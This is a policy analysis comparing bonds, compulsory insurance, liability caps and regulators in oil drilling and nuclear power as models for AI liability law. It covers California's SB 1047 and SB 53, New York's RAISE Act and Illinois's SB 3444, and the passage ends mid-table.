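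Ramakrishnan fears that, for the same reason, AI developers will avoid finding or revealing dangers. Graham and Reilly's remedy resembles his. They wanted the government to have its own experts on measuring spills, and the company to be required to give them all the data they needed.

### Splitting up the regulator

The Interior Department began breaking up MMS within weeks of the blowout. One new agency took over leasing and another revenue. A third, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, became responsible for safety in 2011, according to the National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*.

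Graham and Reilly had asked for a more independent agency. Its director would serve a fixed term that did not end with the president's, and fees from oil companies would fund the agency so that its budget depended less on politicians. They also wanted rules closer to Britain's in the North Sea, where each operator is responsible for managing the dangers of its own installation. This would help because general rules can't cover every well, but officials would need enough expertise to recognize a bad safety plan.

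The breakup freed the officials who inspected rigs from having to bring in revenue. It alone did not solve the problem of pay, and the new safety bureau stayed inside the Interior Department, where political appointees could still influence it.

It is hard to say how much safer the breakup made drilling, because the government also tightened its drilling rules after the spill and four large oil companies set up a nonprofit to contain future leaks. Disasters as large as Deepwater Horizon are also too rare for a useful comparison of their frequency before and after the breakup. The clearest lesson for a new AI agency is that officials who judge whether a model is safe should not also be responsible for the revenue or growth the model would bring.

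### What happened when Texas drillers had to post bonds

In Texas around 2000, a fifth of oil and gas producers had annual revenue below about $27,000, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it so it doesn't leak methane or contaminate groundwater. This typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Plugging a single well could therefore cost the smallest producers several times their annual revenue. A producer could instead go out of business and leave an "orphan" well for the state to deal with.

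In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond. The company that issues the bond promises to pay the state if the producer doesn't meet its obligations. It charges more to a producer with a poor safety record or weak finances, and can refuse to issue a bond.

The law required each producer to post a bond when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil industry, assigned the renewal months, and producers could not change them. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) could therefore compare producers that already needed a bond with similar ones that would need it a few months later.

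Many of the smallest producers left the industry. The *Online Appendix* to the study, in which Boomhower estimates the share that left each year, shows how much this depended on size:

| Size of producer | Left in the year before the requirement | Left in the year it took effect | Left in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
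| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The requirement increased the share of all producers leaving that year by about 5 to 7 percentage points. The smallest four-fifths also cut their output by about 5% once they needed a bond. But most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, so the state lost little oil in getting rid of some of its worst operators.

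Producers that left the industry after the change abandoned 65% fewer wells for each lease they had held, and newly orphaned wells fell from about 16 a month to three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers accounted for this fall in violations, while large drillers' violations barely changed. We would expect this pattern if the small firms had been taking risks they could not pay for. A change in oil prices or in the inspectors' habits would probably have affected the large firms too.

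Blowouts fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs. When Boomhower compared Texas with Louisiana, to account for anything else that might have made drilling safer in both states, the estimated reduction was 51%. That estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 97%. Boomhower also couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he couldn't check whether small producers were responsible for the improvement.

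The evidence is therefore strongest for orphan wells, but the owner of a well knows it will have to be plugged, whereas a blowout may never happen. The study shows convincingly that bonds can stop companies from walking away from a predictable cost, and it gives good but less certain evidence that bonds also make companies more careful about accidents.

### How companies still avoid paying

A bond can also be too small to cover plugging. In Texas its size depends on how many wells a company has, and the largest standard bond, for companies with 100 wells or more, was $250,000. That is at most $2,500 a well, an eighth of the cost of the cheapest typical plugging job. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 oil companies filed for bankruptcy in the state in one year of the pandemic and left many more wells behind. A campaigner quoted in the article expected taxpayers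 to pay for plugging them.

A company can also sell a well before it has to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells with low revenue often change hands, and that the buyers tend to be lower-revenue companies. After a sale, the wells produce about as much as similar wells that stayed with their owners, but they are less likely to end up plugged. One might expect the sold wells to produce more oil if the buyers were simply better at running old wells. The United States has an estimated 2.1 million unplugged abandoned wells. At typical prices, plugging them all would cost between $42 billion and $378 billion.

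Something similar to what Armitage and her colleagues found among oil wells may have happened in other industries. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied illnesses that appear many years after workers come into contact with a dangerous substance. As courts made companies pay for more of these illnesses, a large company could protect itself by leaving the dangerous work to a small one, which might have few assets or no longer exist when the workers fell ill. They found that small firms had become more common in industries with such hazards. Other changes in those industries might explain part of the increase, and the increase does not prove that the work became more dangerous.

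### Paying in advance and paying later

Bonds avoid some of the problems that made liability ineffective at BP. A producer has to pay for the bond now, even if its managers are sure that nothing will go wrong. The price reflects an outsider's estimate of the danger, and a producer that can't get a bond has to stop operating. With ordinary liability, the incentive to take care depends on how seriously the company takes a lawsuit that may be years away or never come.

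The threat of paying later probably still has some effect on companies with money to lose. Before the Texas law changed, large producers that left the industry abandoned about 0.02 wells for each lease they had held, while small ones abandoned about 0.09. But large companies also tend to own more productive wells, which are easier to sell than to abandon, so their wealth may not explain the whole difference.

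The success in Texas depended on regulation as well as liability. The state decided who needed a bond and how large it had to be, and the Railroad Commission could refuse to renew the license of a company without one. The regulator had to keep companies without bonds out of the industry, but it did not have to know the safest way to drill. Weil's insurance plan for AI has a similar division of labor.

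A wealthy AI developer could resemble either BP or a small driller, depending on the size of the accident. A developer with $50 billion in assets could pay for a cyberattack that did $10 billion of damage. As with BP, the main worry would be that its managers misjudged the risk or cared more about the next release than about safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that a race for market share and overconfident founders already distort how AI developers approach safety. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in finding problems that insurance could solve, but BP's example makes the argument plausible.

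If the same developer caused $1 trillion of damage, it would be unable to pay, much like a small driller. A bond would be harder to use here than in Texas. The cost of plugging a well is known and small enough for another company to guarantee, but nobody knows the likely cost of an AI catastrophe. Even a bond as large as the biggest insurance policies would cover only about 1% of $1 trillion in damage. Texas could also rely on larger companies to take over when small producers left. The largest AI developers might take over the work of small ones that left, but they couldn't pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe either.

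A bond could still help with smaller accidents, and it could keep out developers that couldn't pay even for those. But it would have to apply to anyone who trained a sufficiently dangerous model. If it applied only to large companies, they could leave the riskiest work to a startup with few assets, much as oil companies sell old wells to firms that can't afford to plug them.

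## Nuclear power: capped liability, compulsory insurance and a commission

Texas made drillers guarantee a cleanup bill that engineers could estimate in advance. Congress faced a harder problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, because a reactor accident might do more damage than any electric company could pay for, and insurers had no past accidents to learn from. Congress made plant owners buy insurance but capped their liability, and the law is still in force. The plants also need a license from a federal commission, which can shut them down.

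### Who would pay for a reactor accident

*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) describes two aims behind the 1957 law of that name. Congress wanted money to be available to the public after an accident, and it wanted private companies to enter an industry they were avoiding for fear of enormous claims. Arceneaux and her colleagues wrote for the commission that regulates the plants, with substantial help from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool of insurance companies that sells the liability cover and so has an interest in keeping the law.

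At first the government promised to pay most of the damages itself. In 1975 Congress began replacing that promise with a payment shared by all the plant owners. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for one accident:

| Source of the money | Most it would pay |
|---|---|
| Insurance on the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared payment of up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
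| 5% surcharge on the shared payment | $0.75 billion |
| Total, which is the cap on the industry's liability | about $16.3 billion |

The plant's own insurance is cheap. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The required cover rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, as the American Nuclear Society notes. But American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit for the site, so a series of smaller claims could use it up.

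Owners make the shared payment only if damages exceed the plant's own insurance. They pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take about seven years, and some victims might have to wait.

In return for the cap, owners accept something close to strict liability. After a severe release of radiation, they must give up most of their legal defenses, and they are liable for the damage even if a supplier was at fault. Victims don't have to work out which of several companies made the mistake, which they might have had to do after the Macondo blowout.

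Congress would decide whether to pay for damage above the cap, and the Act doesn't say where the money would come from. Taxpayers would bear the loss, or the victims would if Congress refused to pay. The 2011 disaster at three reactors in Fukushima, Japan, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion, about half as much.

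Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. The industry says nobody would build a reactor without it. Congress has extended the system to 2065.

The rules are looser for reactors below 100 megawatts, which are exempt from the shared payment. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would cover further damages up to a limit of $560 million. A single reactor with the same total output would come under the full system. An AI law that applied only above a certain amount of computing power could leave a similar gap.

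### From promoter to regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission regulated the early industry, but Congress had also told it to promote nuclear power. Critics thought it was too lenient with the companies it was trying to encourage, and in 1974 Congress voted to abolish it. The next year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over promotion. The Interior Department split its offshore drilling duties in much the same way, but only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

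The split did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake in 1977, without serious damage. People at the NRC and at the company that made both reactors knew about the earlier mistake, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

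In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the high-pressure water. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but they let it run into February. The agency's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. An agency can therefore give too much weight to an industry's finances even when it has no duty to promote that industry.

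Even so, the NRC's safety record is good. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. If each reactor had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a meltdown every year, there would be only about a 1% chance of a record that clean, so the true risk is probably lower. But the chance would be 64% at a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 96% at 1 in 100,000, so the record is too short to distinguish between those two risks. It also doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the NRC.

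The opposite complaint is that the NRC made reactors too expensive to build. President Trump ordered an overhaul of the agency in May 2025, noting that only two of the reactors authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Trout also describes how a backlash from the public and regulators after Three Mile Island hurt the industry's profits and slowed its growth.

The NRC's rules aren't the only possible reason so few reactors were built. Electric companies had nearly stopped ordering them before the accident, as demand for power grew more slowly than expected. The two reactors in Trump's order, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, went billions of dollars over budget after the NRC had approved their construction. Stricter rules surely raised costs, but how many reactors they prevented is hard to know. If companies burned coal instead, the air pollution killed some people, and nobody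 blamed the NRC for those deaths.

Industry fees pay for most of the work of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as Graham and Reilly wanted for offshore drilling. The NRC says fees provide about $928 million of its roughly $999 million budget for fiscal 2026. It has about $521 million for reactor safety, or $5.5 million for each operating reactor. Some of that goes to reviewing new designs, but the amount per reactor is still five times the average liability premium at a site with one reactor, so far more money goes to supervision than to liability insurance.

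### Did sharing the bill make owners police one another?

The shared payment does little to punish a careless owner. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. The plant's insurance pays $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident pays $100 million for its failed reactor, which is 1% of the damage and the same amount other companies pay for each reactor that had no accident.

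The arrangement gives the other owners only a small financial incentive to watch a careless one. If a reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that costs every owner the full $158 million per reactor, halving that risk would save another owner only $7,900 a year for each reactor it has. The savings for all 95 reactors would come to about $750,000 a year, which might pay for some joint inspections, but someone would have to organize them.

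Owners did not cooperate effectively before Three Mile Island, although Congress had created the shared payment four years earlier. Trout takes this as a sign that a bill owners pay only after an accident may not be enough to make them cooperate. Four years is a short trial, but judging by the arithmetic, he is probably right.

The accident did very little damage that the public could claim for. Insurers had $140 million available and spent about $71 million, including legal costs. They paid living expenses to families who had left the area and lost wages to more than 600 people and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American reactor accident has triggered the shared payment.

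The owner's other losses were much larger. Cleaning up the wrecked reactor cost about $1 billion. The NRC worried that owners might not be able to afford such a cleanup, so it began requiring property insurance, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. A reactor owner has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown even if it never pays a victim, because it would lose the plant. An AI developer might not lose anything comparable, since a criminal could use its model to make a biological weapon without damaging the developer's computers.

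Three Mile Island was a near miss in Weil's sense, since the harm was small and the danger was obvious. The industry changed afterwards because owners realized that another accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them, not because of legal damages. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and passes on good practices.

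INPO relies mostly on peer pressure. But when one company ignored its warnings, INPO shared them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). Telling the NRC was a serious threat because the NRC could revoke a license.

Insurers inspect plants too. ANI employs nuclear engineers and sets each plant's premium partly by what they find. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which sells the property insurance, is owned by its policyholders. It insures only members of INPO and uses INPO's inspections when setting premiums.

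ANI was already insuring nuclear plants when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Trout concedes that skeptics have a point, though nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the insurers. The premiums are also too small to worry an owner much. If a bad inspection doubled the average premium at a one-reactor site, the owner would pay another $1.1 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour earns nearly that much in a day, so an order to shut down would soon cost the owner far more.

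Fear for the industry's reputation also gave owners a reason to keep secrets. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies started to come out. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did. AI developers that depended on one another's reputations might inspect each other more carefully, but they might also help each other hide bad news.

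### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can make a company more careless because someone else will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers reduce accidents only if their inspections, prices and conditions more than offset this effect. In pollution studies that Trout cites, insurance against small, frequent releases sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while insurance against rare, expensive accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them more careful.

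In a 2025 article, Trout tries to explain the difference. Insurers give the most attention to a few large customers, and people in the business told him that policies above about $100 million get much more of it. Specialized insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals do best, because the customers own the company and share the savings from preventing accidents. It also helps if there are few competing insurers, because an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may otherwise lose that customer to a cheaper rival.

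Frontier AI meets several of these conditions. It has only a few leading developers, and each could cause very large losses. Trout also thinks their competition for customers makes outside pressure more useful.

Trout is less worried that the biggest developers couldn't pay. He asks whether they could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. He concludes that Alphabet and Microsoft easily could, that many startups might not, and that OpenAI was a doubtful case. OpenAI has since grown a lot. Investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, and Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that it was raising money at about $1.4 trillion. But $20 billion is only 2% of the damage from a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so Trout's test leaves out the accidents for which inability to pay matters most. OpenAI's value could also collapse after a disaster, just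 when it needed to raise money.

In other ways AI is a poor fit for insurance. Insurers need fairly stable law to set a price, and courts have decided few cases about AI. The technology changes quickly, so past losses are a poor guide to future ones. Criminals may also cause much of the harm, and insurers have struggled with deliberate attacks. Trout finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have thought about but can't measure precisely, and badly with dangers that never occurred to them, such as the September 11 attacks or the long business closures during the pandemic.

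An insurer can also save money by defeating claims instead of preventing harm. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information about break-ins. He thinks strict liability reduces this problem because it leaves less to argue about in court. Under negligence, judges often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer that covered every developer could limit its losses by keeping the whole industry's standards low. This is a reason to prefer strict liability, at least for catastrophes, and Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence doesn't rebut it.

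Trout would require the leading developers to carry a minimum of about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes. The policies could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He hopes they would form a mutual like NEIL. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies set up a joint pool like ANI.

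The mutual is the weakest part of the comparison with nuclear power. When electric companies founded INPO, most of them had a monopoly in their own region, so a company lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Trout recognizes that they would have to trust one another and avoid breaking antitrust law. An insurance requirement would force them to join the same mutual, but it wouldn't make them candid with each other.

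### What AI insurance covers

When Trout studied the market in 2025, the insurance available to AI companies mostly covered small accidents. Brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the harm AI had done so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. But few policies mentioned AI, so insurers could argue that they had never agreed to cover such harm.

Some insurers had begun to exclude AI explicitly. In November 2025 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, was preparing new exclusions for generative AI. Other companies offered policies that covered small and medium-sized accidents involving AI products. These included startups such as Armilla and Testudo, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (where Trout works), and the large insurers Munich Re and Chubb.

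AI catastrophes were almost entirely uninsured. Existing policies nearly always exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what a customer can collect for a single mistake. Insurers told Trout that a few companies might cover an AI catastrophe up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit. He expected nobody to sell coverage above about $500 million unless the government intervened.

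At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with about $1.1 million for a nuclear site with one reactor. The AI premium would be enough to fund a full $500 million payout every 10 to 17 years, and the nuclear premium would fund one about every 450 years. Insurers charge more when they don't know the risk, and they have inspected reactors for decades, so the higher price doesn't mean they have found AI to be 30 or 40 times as dangerous.

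### Should AI developers get a cap?

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a version of the Price-Anderson Act for AI. Developers of the most capable models would be strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. They alone would be liable for those events, but only up to a cap, and they would have to buy insurance. Trout argues that premiums would be unaffordable without a cap, which would deprive society of useful AI. He also thinks that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

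Weil objects to copying the Act. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so he thinks their developers should bear the extreme risk. A cap would shift the worst losses to the public and encourage a company to deploy a system it might otherwise hold back. If the extra liability made developers do less, Weil would consider that a benefit.

Compulsory insurance needs a limit because no insurer will sell unlimited cover. This is also the usual argument for capping liability, but the developer's liability doesn't need the same limit. A driver has to buy a certain amount of car insurance and can still owe more after a bad crash. A law could require an AI developer to buy whatever cover is available and leave it liable for the rest with its own assets.

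A cap would still matter less than either of them suggests if the catastrophe were large enough. Take the developer with $50 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. It can halve that chance for $200 million. The table assumes strict liability and an insurer that adjusts its premium exactly to the risk:

| Most that the developer and its insurer could have to pay | Expected payment | Saving from the precaution |
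|---|---|---|
| $16.3 billion, the nuclear industry's cap | $16.3 million | $8 million |
| $50 billion, the developer's own assets | $50 million | $25 million |
| $70 billion, its assets plus $20 billion of insurance | $70 million | $35 million |
| $200 billion, all of it insured or guaranteed | $200 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion, the whole harm | $1 billion | $500 million |

Weil is right that a low cap would weaken the incentive. The example also contradicts Trout's claim about caps above $200 billion, since the precaution would start to pay for itself at a cap of $400 billion. But with existing insurance, the developer would save at most $35 million by spending $200 million, even with no cap.

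Weil and Trout disagree more sharply about what should happen if a developer can't buy enough insurance. Weil would let the requirement keep a dangerous model off the market. Trout thinks halting AI development because no insurer will cover it would be a hollow victory for safety, and he would have the government help create an insurer. Insurers alone have never decided whether a nuclear plant can run, and even a fully insured owner can't start a reactor until the NRC decides it is safe enough.

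## California and Illinois: bills that traded a regulator against liability

Nuclear plant owners operate under a commission, compulsory insurance and a liability cap, but in two American states, AI developers proposed trading one kind of control for another. In California in 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for a weaker regulator and accepted more liability in return. In Illinois in 2026, OpenAI backed a bill that would have freed developers from liability for catastrophes if they published safety reports. Neither proposal became law. California, Illinois and New York instead adopted disclosure rules with small fines.

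### The regulator California first proposed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Legislature in February 2024. The April version of the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and others likely to match their performance. A developer needed a safety plan before it started training such a model, unless it could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities in advance. The plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not help cause a disaster, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a $500 million cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

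A new Frontier Model Division would have collected fees from developers, reviewed their yearly certifications and written safety guidance. It would have had no power to license a model or order a company to stop. But developers would have had to follow its guidance, and the attorney general could have sued those that didn't. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and 30% for a repeat violation, even if nobody had been hurt.

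The Division would also have helped courts decide what counted as reasonable care by drafting instructions that judges could give to juries. Under these instructions, jurors would have had to consider how a developer's safety plan compared with its rivals' plans and how carefully the developer had looked for dangers.

### Anthropic's case for acting after the harm

In a letter to the legislature on July 23, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if legislators changed it substantially. It wanted them to remove the Division from the bill, along with any state judgment of safety plans in advance. A developer would decide what its plan said, but would have to publish it, follow it and tell the truth about it. If a defect in the plan then contributed to a catastrophe, the company would be more likely to be liable, even if a criminal had misused the model.

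Anthropic's main reason was that officials might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes. The Division would have had to set standards in a field without established practices, and its staff would have had no experience building frontier models. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company feared that detailed rules would lock the industry into bad methods.

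It also explained why a developer should answer for a criminal's actions when a laptop maker does not. A laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

This is close to Weil's argument that developers know more than officials, and it has the same strengths. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in avoiding supervision. Its plan was based on negligence and left out the parts of Weil's proposal that deal with companies that can't pay, namely compulsory insurance and extra damages for near misses. A developer with $50 billion would still have had little financial reason to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster.

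Anthropic also thought its approach should appeal to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they could ignore risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But if a developer ignored a risk that turned out to be real, most of the harm would fall on other people. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about this kind of developer, which underestimates the danger and releases its model first.

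### What the legislature changed

Wiener accepted many of the requests in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the groups behind the bill, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares the April version with Anthropic's requests and the final bill:

| Subject | April version | Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| State body | Frontier Model Division | No new agency | No Division, but a nine-member board and new duties for an existing agency |
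| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" against disaster | Company decides the contents | Reasonable care |
| Penalties when nobody has been hurt | For any violation | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk, dishonesty, or failing to publish or follow a plan | Mainly for an imminent risk to public safety |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
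| Checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Required | Removed | Required |
| Certifications under penalty of perjury | Required | Removed | Removed |

The final bill's penalties were weaker in one respect than Anthropic had asked for. A company that never published a safety plan could have faced a court order, but could have been fined only if its failure hurt someone or created an imminent risk.

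The attorney general would still have had considerable power. The bill that the California Legislature passed barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a judge to enforce this before any harm occurred. To help find violations, the bill required yearly outside audits from 2026 and protected employees who reported dangers. After an injury, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

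The state could also have acted on some near misses that fall outside Weil's plan because they injure nobody. If a developer had broken the law and created an imminent risk, the attorney general could have sought a penalty. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, a first penalty could have reached $100 million. That is a twentieth of the award in Weil's drug-trial example but still large enough for executives to notice.

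The bill also required judges to disregard a corporate structure that a developer had unreasonably set up to avoid liability. This might have stopped a rich company from leaving its riskiest work to a subsidiary with few assets, but it wouldn't have affected an independent startup that couldn't pay damages.

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The company was still worried about the audits and about court orders issued before any harm had occurred. It added that detailed rules might make sense once the industry had better established practices, perhaps in as little as two to three years.

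### Who objected, and why Newsom vetoed the bill

The amendments didn't satisfy most opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the bill "fundamentally flawed" in their *Floor Alert* (2024) and asked for a national approach. OpenAI also wanted the federal government to be in charge, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the problem. Mozilla and two organizations that support openly released models complained that the definitions were vague and that the computing threshold would become obsolete. In a letter after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill worked.

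The Assembly nevertheless passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 (Los Angeles Times, *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, 2024), and the state senate agreed the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29 (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if a smaller, specialized model turned out to be just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions".

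The first objection has some merit. Officials could have changed the computing threshold every year, but the bill covered a newly trained model only if it also cost more than $100 million to train, and they could not have lowered that figure. The bill would not have covered a cheaper model that was good at designing viruses.

The second is weaker. The safety duties concerned only very serious harms, so a developer didn't have to show that its model did ordinary tasks well, such as writing emails. And we can learn little about the worst misuse of a model from the setting in which people normally use it. Someone might get help with a biological weapon from the same chatbot that other people use for homework.

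Both of Newsom's objections were about which models the law should cover. A law that relied entirely on liability would have raised the same question if it singled out frontier models. Newsom didn't say whether he preferred lawsuits or a regulator.

### Disclosure rules and small fines

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The state senate had approved an earlier version 37 to 0, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office. Developers send the incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no power to approve or block a model.

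New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure rules. It gives a regulator a larger role, because developers have to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but that office doesn't license models either.

SB 53 resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal, which called for less supervision before harm in return for clearer liability after a catastrophe. California adopted the light supervision without the extra liability. Victims can still sue for negligence, but they have to persuade a judge that the developer is responsible for what a criminal did with its model, and SB 1047 would have made that easier.

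The fines are tiny by comparison with what developers earn. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $7.4 million an hour. The table shows how long the company would need at that rate to earn the largest fine under each law. It includes the law Illinois adopted in 2026 and, for comparison, the vetoed SB 1047, assuming a model that used $1 billion of computing power:

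| Law | Largest fine for a first violation | Largest fine for a later violation | Time to earn the larger fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $100 million | $300 million | 40 hours |
| SB 53 in California | $1 million | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act in New York | $1 million | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| SB 315 in Illinois | $1 million | $3 million | 24 minutes |

A company that broke several rules could owe more than one fine. But if finishing a required report delayed a model by a day and cost Anthropic 1% of that day's revenue, the company would lose about $1.8 million, which is more than a first fine. Bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

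Published safety plans may matter more in lawsuits. If a developer promised to run a test and didn't, an injured person's lawyers could use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. A developer that expects this might make its promises vague, and California's and New York's laws can't do much to prevent that because they leave most of the details to the company.

### A shield for catastrophes

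Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. OpenAI supported the bill, a notable change after mostly opposing restrictive ones, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have shielded AI developers from liability for "critical harms", which it defined as disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. An AI model also had to have either helped someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction or, without meaningful human involvement, done something that would be a crime if a person did it.

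The developer would have owed nothing if it had published a safety plan and a report on its tests, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer could therefore have escaped liability. The plan had to describe how the company tested its models and what it did about the risks, but it did not have to be adequate. The developer also had to have followed the plan "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that stopped watching for misuse once the model was out might have kept its protection.

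A developer with a similar plan could also have qualified by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for AI models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. Either option would have brought in outside experts, but the developer could have declined both and relied on its own documents.

The shield would also have given companies a reason to learn less about dangers, because recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger. Ramakrishnan fears that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. Under SB 3444, a company could have lost all its protection because of a worrying test result, while one that had run only the tests in a weak plan might have kept it.

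A worse disaster could also have cost the developer less. Suppose a developer's carelessness let a model, acting on its own, steal and destroy $1.2 billion of property. With the shield, the company would have owed nothing. If better safeguards had limited the damage to $900 million, it could have owed the full amount. A company that deliberately let the damage grow would have lost the shield, but no company would have had a financial reason to invest beforehand in keeping a billion-dollar disaster below the threshold.

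### Would a shield give developers certainty?

The case for a liability shield is that a developer would know in advance what it has to do. Without one, it can't be sure what a jury will consider reasonable, and it might keep a useful model off the market for fear of a lawsuit it would probably win. Ramakrishnan thinks something like this happened with vaccines, and that research recovered after Congress protected the makers.

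SB 3444 offered AI developers more complete protection from liability than vaccine makers or nuclear plant owners get, and asked for much less in return. No official had to approve the model, and victims had no fund to claim from. Vaccine makers have to convince a federal agency that a vaccine is safe and effective before they can sell it, and people injured by common vaccines can claim from a public fund. Owners of nuclear plants got a cap on their liability, but they had to accept regulation by a commission, buy insurance and give up most of their legal defenses.

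The main objection is that a shield removes the reason to do more than the rules require. Suppose a developer with $50 billion has met the conditions for the shield, and its model still has a 1% chance of causing a $5 billion disaster. Another $20 million of precautions would halve that chance:

| Rule | Developer's expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Does the $20 million pay for itself? |
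|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50 million | $25 million | Yes |
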